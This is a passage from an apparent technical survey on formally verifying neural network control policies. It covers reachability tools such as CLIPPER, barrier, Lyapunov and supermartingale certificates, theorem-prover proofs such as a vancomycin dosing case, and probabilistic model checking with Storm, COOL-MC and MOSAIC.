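Splitting the starting interval into smaller cells tightens the bounds even when the method is poor. In the interval example, the centre of each cell moves towards 0 as it should, though the cell's width still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. With 58 equal cells, the combined range after ten steps is just under ±1 instead of ±57.7. But a plant with four such variables would need 58⁴ cells, or about 11 million, to be split as finely in every direction. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) gives this curse of dimensionality as the main drawback of reachability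 analysis.

Choosing carefully which cells to split reduces the number of cells needed. One algorithm by Everett and colleagues first simulates random trajectories to estimate the true size of each reachable set. It then keeps splitting the cell whose calculated set extends furthest beyond the simulated one. The simulations only guide the splitting, so the proof does not depend on them.

Better bounds and splitting can also substitute for each other. On one damped oscillator, Xie and Alanwar's Taylor method had to split the starting set into two cells, which took three runs, while the Chebyshev method covered the whole set in one. On larger starting sets, the Taylor method needed three cells where the Chebyshev method needed two, and four where it needed three.

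GPUs have made splitting much faster. In the branch-and-bound method that Li and colleagues describe, the verifier calculates bounds for a cell, discards the cell if the bounds prove the property, and otherwise splits it and repeats the process on the pieces. A GPU can process tens of thousands of cells at the same time, but the number of cells still grows just as fast with the number of state variables.

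### CLIPPER

The methods described so far split the set only at the start, although much of the error arises later. CLIPPER, a tool from Akinwande and colleagues, can split it at any step. It unrolls the loop into a single computation graph whose inputs are the starting state and the disturbance at every step. Linear bounds can then describe the state at step 30 directly in terms of the starting state, without putting a box around the set at each of the 29 steps in between.

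CLIPPER needs linear bounds on the plant as well as on the network. In a model of a car, for example, the position changes by speed times the cosine of the heading. CLIPPER lays a grid over the relevant range of speeds and headings and calculates a lower and an upper value at each grid point, chosen so that together the values enclose the function. It then places one flat surface below all the lower values and another above all the upper ones. These surfaces have the same form as the bounds on the network, so the tool can carry both sets of bounds through the graph together.

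By default CLIPPER still works with one box per step, because that is fast. If a box fails the specification, the tool recalculates the set at that step with bounds that run back through the whole graph. If the result is still too loose, it can split a ReLU into its on and off cases, or cut the set of states at any step in two. After a cut at step 15, each half gets its own, tighter approximations of the policy and the plant from that step onwards. Cutting the starting set instead would help only indirectly, because the resulting cells might all have spread out again by step 15.

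Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances of the AINNCS suite, which comes from an annual competition for neural network controllers. They converted the plants to discrete time. The specification holds in eight instances, and CLIPPER certified six of those eight. For the remaining four instances, it calculated the reachable sets. Akinwande and colleagues also count this as solving an instance, so CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12. CORA, an established tool based on polynomial zonotopes, solved eight. CLIPPER solved every instance that any other tool in the comparison solved.

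The table shows the time in seconds for the eight instances whose specification holds.

| Instance | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | inconclusive |
| Unicycle (simple car model) | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
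| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive | inconclusive |

On these eight, CLIPPER certified only one more instance than CORA, attitude control, which two other tools also certified. CORA was 3 to 14 times faster on Unicycle and the two Navigation instances. It also produced the smallest final set on six of the 12 instances, compared with two for CLIPPER. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping is the likely reason. CLIPPER reports each set as an upright box, which fits loosely when the set turns with the vehicle, as it does in Unicycle and Navigation. CLIPPER compensates by splitting more, which takes time. Its advantage is clearest on larger systems, including a model aircraft with 12 state variables on which CORA was inconclusive.

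An instance's difficulty depends on more than its number of state variables. Spacecraft docking has only four variables and a linear plant, yet every tool that could attempt it failed. Its starting set is wide, with each position coordinate ranging from 70 to 106. The policy matters too. Navigation 1 and 2 have the same plant, specification and network size, but the second policy was trained adversarially to make it robust to small input changes. CLIPPER took an eighth as long on the second policy as on the first, and CORA about a thirty-sixth as long.

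CLIPPER never split a ReLU on any of these instances. The Unicycle policy has 500 ReLUs, but only seven were unstable in the tool's first pass. Networks can make verification arbitrarily hard in theory, but most of the error here came from approximating the plant, not the policies.

To isolate the benefit of splitting at later steps, Akinwande and colleagues compared it with splitting only the starting set, using 96 cells in both cases. Splitting at later steps made the volume of the final set 1.4 times smaller on Unicycle and 1.7 times smaller on attitude control, but took 25% and 15% longer. Because Unicycle has four state variables and attitude control has six, these reductions make the set only about 8% narrower per variable on average. More detailed approximations of the plant in Unicycle made the set at step 15 about 3.3 times smaller in volume but took 88 seconds instead of 12.

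Akinwande and colleagues ran all the tools themselves on one workstation. They checked each competitor's settings against its competition entry, and repeated the CORA runs after finding they had used general settings instead of the tuned ones. Three of the five competing tools normally work in continuous time in this competition, and one of them, CROWN-Reach, needed changes to its source code. The ranking therefore applies to discrete-time problems.

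Converting the problems to discrete time also changes them. Akinwande and colleagues followed the competition organisers' guidance and used forward Euler steps, which treat the rate of change as constant during each step. Their proofs don't cover the states between steps. In TORA, the cart behaves like a weight on a spring without friction, so its swings would stay the same size if the actuator did nothing. Each Euler step of 0.5 seconds enlarges the swing by about 12%, so it triples in ten steps. This probably explains why the specifications of TORA 2 and TORA 3 fail in the CLIPPER comparison. Xie and Alanwar used a more accurate integration method and report that they proved the published specification for TORA with the same two types of network.

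The settings listed for TORA 1 are also hard to reconcile with its result. With the listed step of 1 second, the cart's position passes −2.3 at the third step under any policy, which is outside the permitted range of ±2. Five tools still certified the instance, so they probably used a different step.

A further test used an emergency braking system whose policy receives artificial camera images. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these. They settled 1,105 without using the network, by calculating how far the car could travel if the policy never braked. Following sets of states through the network and the plant settled only the other 11. The image experiments took 120 GPU-hours in total.

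### Working backwards from the goal

Another way to limit the growth of error is to compute each set over fewer steps. Backward reachability starts from the goal and calculates a set of states from which the loop is certain to reach it. Unlike a forward set, this set has to leave out any doubtful state. If the forward set after 25 steps lies inside the set that is certain to reach the goal in another 25, the policy meets a 50-step reach specification, though each calculation covers only 25 steps.

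Running a network backwards is difficult because, as Everett and colleagues note, its weight matrices and activation functions often have no inverse, so many different observations can lead to the same action. They proposed an early method that uses linear bounds to get around this. According to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), forward analysis still dominates because existing backward methods scale poorly, although relying on forward analysis alone often amplifies the weaknesses of reachability analysis. The FABRIC algorithm combines new backward methods with forward analysis and outperformed earlier methods in its developers' own tests. Its stated aim is to reduce some of the scaling problems, and it can still fail on a policy with a large state and a long horizon.

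## Certificates that hold for unlimited time

Following sets of states forward can prove a policy safe only up to the step where the calculation stops. A certificate removes this limit. It is a set of states, or a function of the state, with properties that a verifier can check on a single step and that together prove a fact about every trajectory.

### How one step can stand for all of them

The simplest certificate is an invariant set, which is a set I of states that the closed loop cannot leave:

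for every s in I, g(s, f(s)) is in I

If I also contains every allowed starting state and no unsafe state, the loop is safe forever. The proof is by induction. The trajectory starts in I, and if it is in I at step t, the condition puts it in I at step t+1, so it is in I at every step.

For the loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) from the previous section, checking one step is enough. That step maps the range [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5], which lies inside [−1, 1], so a trajectory that starts in [−1, 1] never leaves it. However, the check needs good bounds. The crude interval calculation gave [−1.5, 1.5] for the same step, so a tool that used it could not confirm that [−1, 1] is invariant.

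The set of all safe states is usually not invariant. A car 5 m from an obstacle at 10 m/s has not crashed yet, but with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s every second it will. A barrier function *h* describes a smaller set, the states where h ≥ 0. It must be at least 0 in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. In discrete time, it must also satisfy

h(s(t+1)) ≥ (1 − α)·h(s(t)) whenever h(s(t)) ≥ 0

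for some α between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is never negative, so by induction h never becomes negative. The continuous-time condition, which Li and colleagues give in their tutorial, is that h may fall at a rate of at most αh for some positive α.

For the car, the distance that would remain after braking fully to a stop can serve as a barrier function, h = d − v²/(2b). At 10 m/s and 12 m from the obstacle, h is 2 m. With α = 1 per second, h may fall no faster than 2 m/s. At constant speed h would fall at 10 m/s, so the car must already brake at 4 m/s². When h reaches 0, the car must brake fully, and h then stays at 0 until the car stops.

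Many papers use control barrier functions, which only require that some action satisfies the condition. The function h above is one, because the car can always brake fully. Such a function proves that a safe controller exists, but the policy that brakes only at 5 m still crashes. Verifying a particular policy requires showing that the condition holds for the action it chooses.

A Lyapunov function V proves that the state converges to a target point. It is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ per step:

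V(s(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(s(t))

In the example, V = x² falls to a quarter of its value at every step, so κ = 0.75 and after t steps V is at most 0.25ᵗ times its starting value. From a start in [−1, 1], the state is within 0.01 of the target after seven steps. Any set of the form V < ρ is invariant if the same inequality holds throughout the set.

Verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN accept only boxes as input, but the set V < ρ is often curved. Li and colleagues therefore have the verifier check that for every state s in a box around the set, either V(s) is at least ρ, or the next state is still in the box and V has shrunk enough. They warn that the simpler condition, requiring V to shrink everywhere in the box, is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists.

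The same scheme handles bounded disturbances. If wind or friction can add at most ν to V at each step, the set V ≤ ρ remains invariant as long as ν ≤ κρ. Suppose a disturbance w of up to 0.05 acts on the example. Then (0.5x + w)² is at most 0.5x² + 2w², which gives κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.005. The smallest ρ that works is 0.01, so a state that starts within ±0.1 stays there forever. The true reachable sets settle at exactly this range.

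### When the plant is random

Random disturbances can make it impossible to guarantee that a system stays in any useful set, because a long enough run of bad luck may push it out. A supermartingale certificate instead limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. It is a nonnegative function W whose expected value after a step is never higher than its current value. If W is at most 1 in every starting state and at least 100 in every unsafe state, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%.

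To see why, suppose we stop the trajectory when it first enters an unsafe state, or at step T if it hasn't by then. W never rises in expectation, so its expected value at the stopping point is still at most 1. If p is the chance that the trajectory has become unsafe by step T, this expected value is at least 100p, so p is at most 0.01. The bound does not depend on T, so it holds for any number of steps. This is Ville's inequality, which *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) applies with a bound equal to the starting value divided by the threshold.

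For example, suppose a deviation of 1 mm doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3 at each step. Its expected size stays the same, because 2 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 1. The deviation in millimetres can therefore serve as W, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 mm is at most 1%. The exact chance is 1 in 128, or about 0.8%. Certificates generally give one-sided bounds like this. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) describes them as a way to avoid the exhaustive computation needed for the exact probability.

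Some systems have no useful certificate of this kind. If normally distributed noise acts on the loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), every step has a small chance of pushing the state beyond ±2, and over unlimited time this is certain to happen. *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) notes that the supermartingale condition requires a form of stability that not every system has.

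A common compromise, used in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018), lets the expected value of the barrier function rise by up to c per step. If the function is at most γ at the start and at least 1 in unsafe states, the chance of a violation within T steps is at most γ + cT. With γ = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the bound is 2% for 100 steps and 11% for 1,000. It reaches 100% at 9,900 steps, so the relaxed certificate is useful only for a limited horizon.

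### Finding an invariant by propagation

One way to find an invariant set is to propagate sets of states until no new states appear. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) do this for trained policies in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* and describe their method as the first for unlimited time. At each step, their tool checks whether the newest set lies inside the union of the earlier ones. If it does, no further step can add a new state, so that union is invariant. The policy is safe if none of the sets contains an unsafe state.

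Whether the sets stop growing depends on their shape. Bacci and colleagues studied a task in which a car must follow another without hitting it. Boxes don't record the distance between the cars, so the calculated sets soon include a crash. Octagons record the distance but also each car's position along the road, which grows forever, so every new set contains new states. They designed a shape for this task that records the distance and ignores the absolute position, and with it the sets stopped growing.

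They trained policies with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and allowed 300 seconds to verify each one. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each, or 32 each for the bouncing ball task, where the policy must hit a ball to keep it bouncing. The average steps and times in the table cover only the successful runs.

| Task | Policies proved safe | Average steps until the sets stopped growing | Average time |
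|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, with boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Car following, exact sensors | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Car following, sensor error up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.001 s per step | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.02 s per step | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

On cart-pole, 27 steps cover only 0.027 seconds of motion, yet the proof holds for all time. Such a proof rules out the instability that many cart-pole policies show beyond the training horizon. But Bacci and colleagues dropped the limits on the cart's position, so their proofs show only that the pole stays within 12° of upright, and the cart may roll away.

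Bacci and colleagues conclude that only a few policies remained safe once the sensors had errors. Some of the other 17 may be safe too, because the method returns an inconclusive answer when a set of states it computes includes an unsafe one.

The listed settings for the car-following task are also hard to reconcile with the proofs. The car starts 30 to 50 m behind another car, approaches it at 8 m/s, and can brake at 1 m/s² at most. It needs 8²/2 = 32 m to match the other car's speed, so it would crash under any policy if it started 30 m behind. The experiments probably used different values.

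### Certificates that are neural networks

In the method of Bacci and colleagues, a person must choose the shapes. When the plant and policy are polynomial, sum-of-squares programming can search for a certificate automatically. It looks for a polynomial whose required inequalities can be proved by writing expressions as sums of squares. Neural network policies usually don't fit this form, so researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate.

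Training penalises the network at sampled states where it violates the certificate's conditions. A verifier then searches the whole region for violations, and any it finds become new training examples. This loop is called counterexample-guided synthesis, and *VeRecycle* (2025) describes it as the state of the art for certificates that bound the probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state.

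Only the final verification proves that a certificate is valid. A certificate that fails at 0.01% of states, an error rate that may be excellent for an image classifier, is invalid because the induction breaks wherever a trajectory passes through one of those states.

With a learned certificate, the verifier checks one step from every state in the invariant region instead of applying the policy fifty times in a row from the starting set. The invariant region can be much larger than the starting set, and checking each step involves the policy, the plant and the certificate's values before and after the step. If the verifier splits the region into cells, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does when splitting a starting set.

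In continuous time, the verifier also needs bounds on the certificate's gradient, which determines how fast the certificate's value changes as the system moves. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this final verification as the main computational bottleneck. Many earlier methods passed the exact conditions to a general solver for logical formulas with arithmetic, which scaled poorly to larger networks. Vertovec and colleagues instead compute linear bounds on the certificate, its gradient and the system's dynamics, and divide the region further only where the bounds are too loose. They report verifying larger certificate networks than the solver-based methods could handle. Their certificates are control barrier functions, so a successful check does not show that a particular trained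 policy is safe.

Li and colleagues treat checking a certificate as an ordinary verification task for alpha-beta-CROWN. The verifier first uses gradient descent to search for a state that violates the condition, and starts branch-and-bound only if it finds none. A Lyapunov function V needs special treatment near the target, because V and its change both approach 0 there and even a tiny approximation error makes the sign impossible to determine. For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues leave out a small set around the target and prove that every trajectory reaches this set in finite time and stays there.

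They also recommend certified training, which includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective. The bounds depend smoothly enough on the network's weights for gradient descent to improve them, so training pushes the policy and certificate towards a form that is easy to verify. For a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, they report that verification was 5 times faster than for a model trained on counterexamples alone. This result is for a single system, and the figure does not include training time.

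Reinforcement learning often already estimates a value function, which can be turned into a certificate. This function gives the expected discounted reward from each state under a policy. Suppose a policy stays at a goal once it gets there, and earns a reward of 1 per step at the goal and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value is 10 at the goal, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. Subtracting these values from 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9, a function that falls as the policy approaches the goal.

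*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for random plants. Its certificates cover temporal requirements well beyond safety, including tasks that a robot must complete repeatedly. If a policy meets such a requirement with probability 1, its value function under a suitable reward yields a valid certificate, given some conditions on how long the policy takes. Routine policy evaluation could therefore replace a difficult search for a certificate.

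A value function learned from samples is approximate, so it would still need verification. Abate and colleagues tested their theory on small grid worlds, where they could calculate the values by solving a system of equations and confirm the results with a separate tool. Their experiments did not include continuous states, which the theorems also cover.

### Dividing the proof between network and plant

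A person can also work out the invariant by hand and leave only a step-wise property for the network verifier. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) splits the proof into two statements, that the network has a property ψ and that any controller with property ψ keeps the whole system safe. A person proves the second statement in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of the proof. This proof doesn't involve the network's weights.

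The example is a car in a crosswind that changes by at most 1 unit per step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre of the road with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading y and the previous reading z, and returns a change c in sideways velocity. The property ψ is that |c + 2y − z| < 1.25 whenever both readings are within ±3.25.

The car's next position equals c + 2y − z plus terms for the sensor errors and the change in wind. The condition ψ keeps c + 2y − z strictly within ±1.25. The sensor errors contribute at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the wind at most 1, so the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 units from the centre. The next reading is then within ±3.25, so ψ applies again. If the road extends 3 units to each side, the car never leaves it. Daggitt and colleagues proved this in four theorem provers.

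*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. In the paper's model, the concentration from each dose rises to a peak and then decays. If a patient absorbs the drug at 1 per hour and eliminates it at 0.1 per hour, the peak comes after about 2.6 hours. The network gives a dose every 12 hours. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and its inputs are the current concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

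The network must never choose a dose whose own peak, added to the current concentration, would exceed the safe limit. The peak is proportional to the dose, so this condition is linear and an ordinary network verifier, here Marabou, can check it. The rest of the proof is an induction in the theorem prover Rocq. By the time of a new dose, every earlier dose is past its peak, so the concentration from earlier doses can only fall. The total therefore stays within the limit until the next decision, when the same argument applies.

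The Rocq proof covers any patient whose body follows the model, but the network check uses fixed absorption and elimination rates and has to be repeated for each new set of values. Sirman and colleagues also acknowledge that the Rocq proof uses Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof.

The formal statement also has a gap, because the total concentration in the theorem adds up only the doses the network gave and leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start. The induction could probably be extended to include that drug if its concentration has already peaked.

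The case study demonstrates the method, but Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats infections. They trained it to imitate a rule-based dosing scheme on 50 simulated patients, without reinforcement learning. The safety property sets only an upper limit on the drug concentration, so a network that gave almost no drug would satisfy it while the infection got worse.

### When no certificate turns up

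A search that finds no certificate gives an "unknown" verdict. The search may have covered only quadratic functions when the loop requires a more complicated one, or training may have stopped too early.

Recent theorems show that certificates often exist in principle. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that one exists whenever a stochastic discrete-time system meets a reach-avoid specification with the same guarantee from every starting state in a closed and bounded set. Earlier results for unlimited time covered only individual starting states. For continuous time and a finite horizon, *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that a polynomial certificate exists if the system is safe with some margin and noise acts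 in every direction. But the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the polynomial has to be, so a failed search is inconclusive even in these cases.

A certificate also depends on the plant's rule, because the condition compares each state with the next one. The rule can include unknown quantities such as friction or sensor error, but only within stated bounds.

Most certificates in use cover safety or convergence to a target. If a robot must visit two offices repeatedly, for example, the certificate must also track which parts of the task the robot has completed, which gives the verifier more states to check.

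## Model checking of temporal and probabilistic properties

Many tasks involve more than staying safe or settling at a target. A delivery robot may have to collect a parcel before it visits the customer, keep returning to its charger, or answer a call within ten seconds. Model checking can handle such requirements when they are expressed as formulas. A model checker covers every behaviour of a finite model of the system, and either proves that the formula holds or finds a violation. For a probabilistic model, the checker computes the probability that the formula holds.

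### Three logics

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of states. Its basic statements are true or false in a single state, for example "the robot is in office 1". LTL joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "implies" (⇒), and adds operators for time. □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". The expression p U q means that p holds until q becomes true, which must happen at some point. For the office robot mentioned earlier, Manganaris and colleagues give the formula

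□◇office1 ∧ □◇office2 ∧ □(busy ⇒ ¬conference) ∧ ◇breakroom

□◇office1 means that at every moment the robot will visit office 1 again later, so it visits infinitely often. The formula also requires the robot to avoid the busy conference room and visit the break room at least once.

LTL has no clock. Signal temporal logic (STL) attaches time intervals to the operators and compares measured quantities with thresholds. For a taxiing aircraft at a distance of d metres from the centre line, the formula

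□[0,20] (|d| ≤ 5)

means that the aircraft stays within 5 m of the line for 20 seconds. STL also assigns each trajectory a robustness, a number for how far it is from breaking the formula. If the aircraft strays by at most 3.2 m, the robustness is 1.8, and if it strays by 6 m, the robustness is −1. Manganaris and colleagues describe how Hashemi and colleagues (2023) used this number to verify whole trajectories with a single check on one network. They built a network that maps a starting state directly to the robustness of its entire trajectory, and an ordinary network verifier then checked whether any allowed start makes the output negative.

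Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts limits on probabilities:

P≤0.01 (◇≤100 collision)

This formula holds if the chance of a collision within 100 steps is at most 1%. A single colliding trajectory would violate the LTL formula □¬collision, however unlikely that trajectory is.

### An ordered task as plain reachability

Consider a robot that must visit room A, then room B, and never enter room C on the way. In LTL this is

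¬C U (A ∧ (¬C U B))

Whether the robot has succeeded depends on its past positions as well as its current one. A finite automaton can record the relevant part of this history, and here it needs four states.

| Automaton state | Robot enters A | Robot enters B | Robot enters C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A visited | Start | Failed |
| A visited | A visited | Done | Failed |
| Done | Done | Done | Done |
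| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The model checker pairs every state of the environment with every state of the automaton. If the building has 100 positions, the paired model, called the product, has 400 states. A robot in the corridor that has already been to A is in a different state from one there that has not. The requirement holds if the trajectory reaches any pair that contains "Done", so the ordered task becomes a plain reach specification on the product.

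If the robot must also avoid C after finishing, "Done" needs a transition to "Failed", and the trajectory must reach "Done" without ever reaching "Failed".

Tasks that repeat forever need a different test. Every LTL formula translates into an automaton that reads infinite sequences. For the task of visiting two offices endlessly, Manganaris and colleagues show an automaton that cycles through three states as the robot visits office 1 and office 2. A trajectory satisfies the formula if the automaton returns to its starting state infinitely often. A checker can decide whether this happens by analysing the cycles in the product of the model and the automaton, because a trajectory that runs forever through a finite model must revisit some states.

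The automaton can be large. If a robot must visit ten rooms in a fixed order, the automaton only has to count the rooms visited, which takes 11 states. If the order is free, it has to record which rooms the robot has visited, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

The product also shows when a policy lacks information. If the routes to A and B split at a junction, a policy that sees only the robot's position and always takes the same action there cannot complete the task. It needs the automaton's state as an extra input, or its own memory.

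### The cost of a finite model

Physical systems have continuous states, so model checking them requires dividing the state space into cells. Cart-pole has four state variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. With ten cells per variable, the model has 10⁴ = 10,000 states, which is easy for a model checker. A quadrotor with 12 state variables has 10¹² states. Storing one 8-byte probability per state would take 8 terabytes, or 32 with the four-state automaton. Ten cells per variable is also coarse, since each cell covers 2.4° if the pole may lean up to 12° in either direction.

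Two states in the same cell can lead to different actions and then to different cells, so a model that follows only the centre of each cell can miss a violation.

According to Manganaris and colleagues, methods that use discrete models support the widest range of temporal specifications, but in most cases it is unrealistic to assume that such a model represents the environment faithfully. They add that these methods have attracted less attention than more scalable ones. Their main early example is work by Sun and colleagues (2019), who assumed linear dynamics and verified a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor equipped with a laser scanner.

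### From a policy to a Markov chain

A Markov decision process leaves the choice of action open. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, and the process becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has a fixed probability of leading to each other state. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give a small example. From position A, the action "up" leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8. The action "down" leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6. The policy chooses "up" 30% of the time and "down" 70% of the time. The chain therefore moves from A

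- to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06,
- to C with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52,
- to D with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

To extend the example, let B be the goal and D a crash, and let C always lead back to A. If p is the probability of ever reaching B from A, then

p = 0.06 + 0.52p

because the robot either gets to B at once or returns to A by way of C and faces the same odds again. The solution is p = 0.125. A chain with a million states gives up to a million such equations, which the checker solves together. With a limit of three steps, the robot can reach B directly or after one detour through C, so the probability is 0.06 + 0.52 × 0.06, or about 0.091.

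Storm, a widely used probabilistic model checker, solves such equations for the whole chain. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) notes that Storm's result is accurate up to a small numerical error. Simulation instead estimates the probability from sampled paths.

A checker can also compute the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve, instead of evaluating one fixed policy. In the extended example, the probability of reaching B is 100% if the policy always chooses "up" and 0% if it always chooses "down", so the result of 12.5% is due to the policy and not the task. The 2026 paper uses such limits as a reference for policies written by language models.

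COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies to Storm, builds only the part of the chain that the policy can reach. It queries the policy in the initial state, adds the states that can follow, and repeats this for every new state. Because it never analyses the network's weights, a larger network only makes each query slower.

Researchers have since applied this approach to different kinds of policies. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses a model whose trajectories end in survival or death, and labels its states with clinical conditions so that formulas can refer to them. *COOL-MC* (2026) examines policies for maintaining a network of bridges. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) builds the chain for policies that run on imperfect quantum hardware. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of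 Large Language Models* (2025) builds it for language models that choose each action from the current state alone.

The computed probability is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. If the 0.2 in the example is an estimate and the true value lies between 0.15 and 0.25, the chance of reaching B is between 9.7% and 15.2%. An interval Markov decision process stores such ranges instead of single numbers. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows that Storm supports these models, as well as models in which the policy sees only part of the state.

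### Policies that choose at random

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train stochastic policies, which output a probability for each action and then draw an action at random using those probabilities. The original version of COOL-MC simplified such a policy by always following its most likely action. Gross and Spieker instead include every action with a probability above zero, weighted as in the example. They compared the two approaches on policies for three small games.

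| Game and event | Probability, likeliest action only | Probability, actual policy | States in the chain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: chicken crosses the road | 0.7 | 0.7 | 123 / 496 | 2.5 s / 11 s |
| Crazy Climber: falling object hits the climber | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8,192 / 40,960 | 146 s / 1,313 s |
| Avoidance: collision within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 625 / 15,625 | 1.5 s / 1,325 s |

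In the last two columns, the first figure is for the likeliest action only.

In Crazy Climber, the simplified policy never collides, while the actual policy collides with probability 1.0. Both results are correct for their own policies, so a verification report has to state which version will be deployed. The collision test has no time limit, and a policy that keeps running a tiny risk of collision will eventually collide. A probability of 1.0 therefore does not show whether the climber lasts ten steps or ten million. The test in Avoidance has a limit of 100 steps, which makes its result more informative.

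Gross and Spieker also checked the games without any policy. For Freeway, this gave an upper bound of 1.0 on the chance of crossing, and the trained policy falls well short of it.

Building only the reachable part of the model saved no states for the stochastic policies, whose chains had exactly as many states as the complete model of the game in every test. This is probably because such policies usually give every action at least a small probability, so they can reach every state that any policy can reach. Building the chains took nearly all the time. At the speed of the Crazy Climber test, about 0.03 seconds per state, building a chain of a trillion states would take around 1,000 years.

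The method requires finite sets of states and actions and a policy without memory. The games are also simplified. The Freeway model, for instance, keeps the chicken in the middle column and has fewer pixels than the original.

### Regions in place of single states

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduces MOSAIC, a method for policies with continuous states and unreliable actuators. In its tests, each action runs twice by mistake with probability 0.2. A single starting state is easy to handle because each step has only two outcomes, so seven steps give at most 2⁷ = 128 trajectories. Covering a range of starting states is harder because the range contains infinitely many.

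MOSAIC therefore works with boxes of states. It first uses branch and bound to find which action the policy takes in each part of a box. For each action, it extends the network with a layer whose output is negative when the policy chooses that action and positive otherwise. It then splits the box until the bounds on this output show that, within each piece, the policy takes the action either everywhere or nowhere.

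Once the action is the same throughout a piece, interval arithmetic gives two boxes containing the states reachable from that piece, one if the action runs once (probability 0.8) and one if it runs twice (probability 0.2). These boxes become the next states of the model, and the process repeats up to the horizon.

Although the policy is fixed, the resulting model is a Markov decision process, whose choices represent uncertainty about which piece of the box contains the real state. The checker assumes the worst choice at every step, so its result is an upper bound on the failure probability for every state in the box. For example, if one half of a starting box has a failure probability of 0.04 and the other half has 0.2, the whole box gets a bound of 0.2. MOSAIC then refines the model by splitting starting boxes with high bounds, so that safer regions no longer share a bound with riskier ones.

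Bacci and Parker tested policies with three layers of 64 units over seven steps. For the pendulum, where the policy must keep a pole upright by turning it at one end, the model had about 160,000 states and grew to 225,000 after 50 refinement steps. This took about 50 minutes. Part of the starting region had an upper bound of zero. Cart-pole needed about 75,000 states and 30 minutes. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) adds that the cart-pole bounds were close to 0 for most of the starting region and reached 0.33 in a few places.

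Seven steps of cart-pole cover only 0.14 seconds at the usual 0.02 seconds per step, and the pole can take longer than that to fall even under a bad policy. Bacci reports that longer horizons on the pendulum timed out because the number of states grew exponentially. Boxes still worked better than listing every state to three decimal places, which took more than five hours beyond six steps.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extended the approach to stochastic policies. Such a policy can choose "left" with probability 0.62 in one corner of a region and 0.88 in another, so the model has to store a range of probabilities, which makes it an interval Markov decision process.

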